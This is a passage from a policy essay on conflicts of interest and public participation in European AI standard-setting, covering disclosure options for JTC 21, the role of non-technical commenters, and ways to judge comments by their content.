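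But the Commission's 2016 rules on expert groups are more flexible than its answer suggests. They distinguish people appointed in a personal capacity, who must act independently, from organisations, including companies, that can send their own representatives. The rules on personal conflicts of interest apply to the independent members. JTC 21 could copy this distinction and label a company's engineer as a representative of her company.

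People with no financial interests drafted the code of practice, but the companies shared their knowledge with them through comments and workshops. Critics thought the companies had too much access.

The Commission has also avoided a conflict of interest in its own checks on standards. It previously used the consultancy EY to assess drafts, but EY also works for technology companies and has people in JTC 21. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that EY would not assess the AI standards. Officials assess them instead.

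JTC 21 could choose from several rules:

| Rule | What it would achieve | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone with a financial interest | No company could help write rules for its own products | The committee would lose practical knowledge and many of its most active members |
| Keep such people out of deciding roles | An editor couldn't reject a comment that would cost her employer money | The committee might struggle to find enough editors |
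| Require everyone to disclose employers and relevant clients | Members could see when several experts spoke for the same company | The company could still exert influence, but openly |

Disclosure would deal with a problem that several insiders described. One anonymous expert saw people from seven countries make very similar points at a meeting, as if there were a consensus, and then realised that they "all have the same line manager". Dornier saw an expert defend a comment from a company colleague who represented another country. These anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but a member who knew everyone's employer could immediately discount such support.

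Consultants would be harder to cover, because they may owe their clients confidentiality. The committee could ask who pays for a consultant's standards work, rather than for a full client list. A consultant who couldn't reveal even that could still send comments through a national body.

The effect of disclosure on people's judgement is less clear. In a survey of journal reviewers, *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, most said they read a paper more carefully if its author had a financial tie to the drug's manufacturer. About two-thirds said they would not change their recommendation if they found no fault in the study. Disclosure ought to work this way, but the survey relied on reviewers' own accounts, which may make their behaviour look better than it is.

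It seems better to let people with a stake in a standard contribute, while disclosing their interests and keeping them out of deciding roles, than to exclude them. An engineer from an AI company could explain why a test is impractical, and someone with nothing to gain could write the committee's answer. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* describes a proposal by some academics that goes further, a "twin track" in which the Commission would preside over the drafting of technical standards that support digital laws.

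### What people without technical credentials know

Technical experts can share an assumption that none of them questions. ISO and IEC's AI standards define risk as something that affects an organisation's aims. An expert who sits on both SC 42 and JTC 21 told Corporate Europe Observatory that this definition would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against opportunity and profit. The expert said nobody in SC 42 challenged it until JTC 21 had to apply it to a law on safety and fundamental rights.

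People affected by a system may also know facts that its developers have no way to record. Suppose a hospital uses an AI phone system to decide how urgently callers need care. A woman with a speech impairment gives up after it gets her words wrong three times. If the hospital tests the system only on completed calls, her call won't be in the data. She can report what happened without knowing statistics, and a statistician could quickly see why it matters.

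Other questions have no technical answer. For example, the AI Act requires providers to reduce the remaining risks of a high-risk system to an acceptable level. An engineer can estimate how many urgent cases the telephone system will miss, and calibration questions can test the accuracy of her estimates. But neither her degree nor her score on those questions gives her special authority on how many missed cases patients should accept.

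Organisations such as ANEC and ETUC can represent these people. The EU supports that work with annual grants averaging about €1.37 million for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, which cover all their standards activities, not just AI. This is useful because few patients would want to spend three years reading drafts. But a professional representative may never have heard of the woman who gave up on the telephone system. If a standards body screens out commenters without technical qualifications, it loses her account unless someone else passes it on.

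### Can committees judge comments by their content alone?

Editors can judge some comments without knowing anything about the author. Anyone who knew the relevant mathematics could check the proof that the output of NIST's random number generator was biased, so the authors' job titles were irrelevant. But NIST had no specialist in that branch of mathematics. Editors who judge comments by their content need more expertise themselves, even though the commenters don't need credentials.

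Many comments can't be checked that way because they report experience. If someone writes that independent testing would cost a small hospital €40,000, the editor needs to know where the figure came from. An invoice or a named supplier would be better evidence than a doctorate. Who sent the comment still matters, since a company that sells tests and a hospital that buys them have opposite reasons to misstate the cost.

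Editors short of time may be tempted to filter by credentials, for example by reading professors' comments first when there are more than a thousand to answer. Technical language used to be another rough guide to who knew the subject, but language models have made it unreliable. With their help, a patient with a real complaint and someone who has invented one can both write like an engineer.

A committee could reduce the effect of commenters' status by having editors draft answers to comments before seeing who wrote them. The editors would then check each commenter's organisation and interests, and record any reason for changing an answer. This wouldn't work for every comment, because an account of running a particular hospital, for example, tends to identify its author.

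JTC 21's enquiry tables already hide individual commenters' identities, but only after national committees have chosen which comments to forward. On the British committee, a patient would first have to convince a group made up mostly of industry experts and academics to forward their comment.
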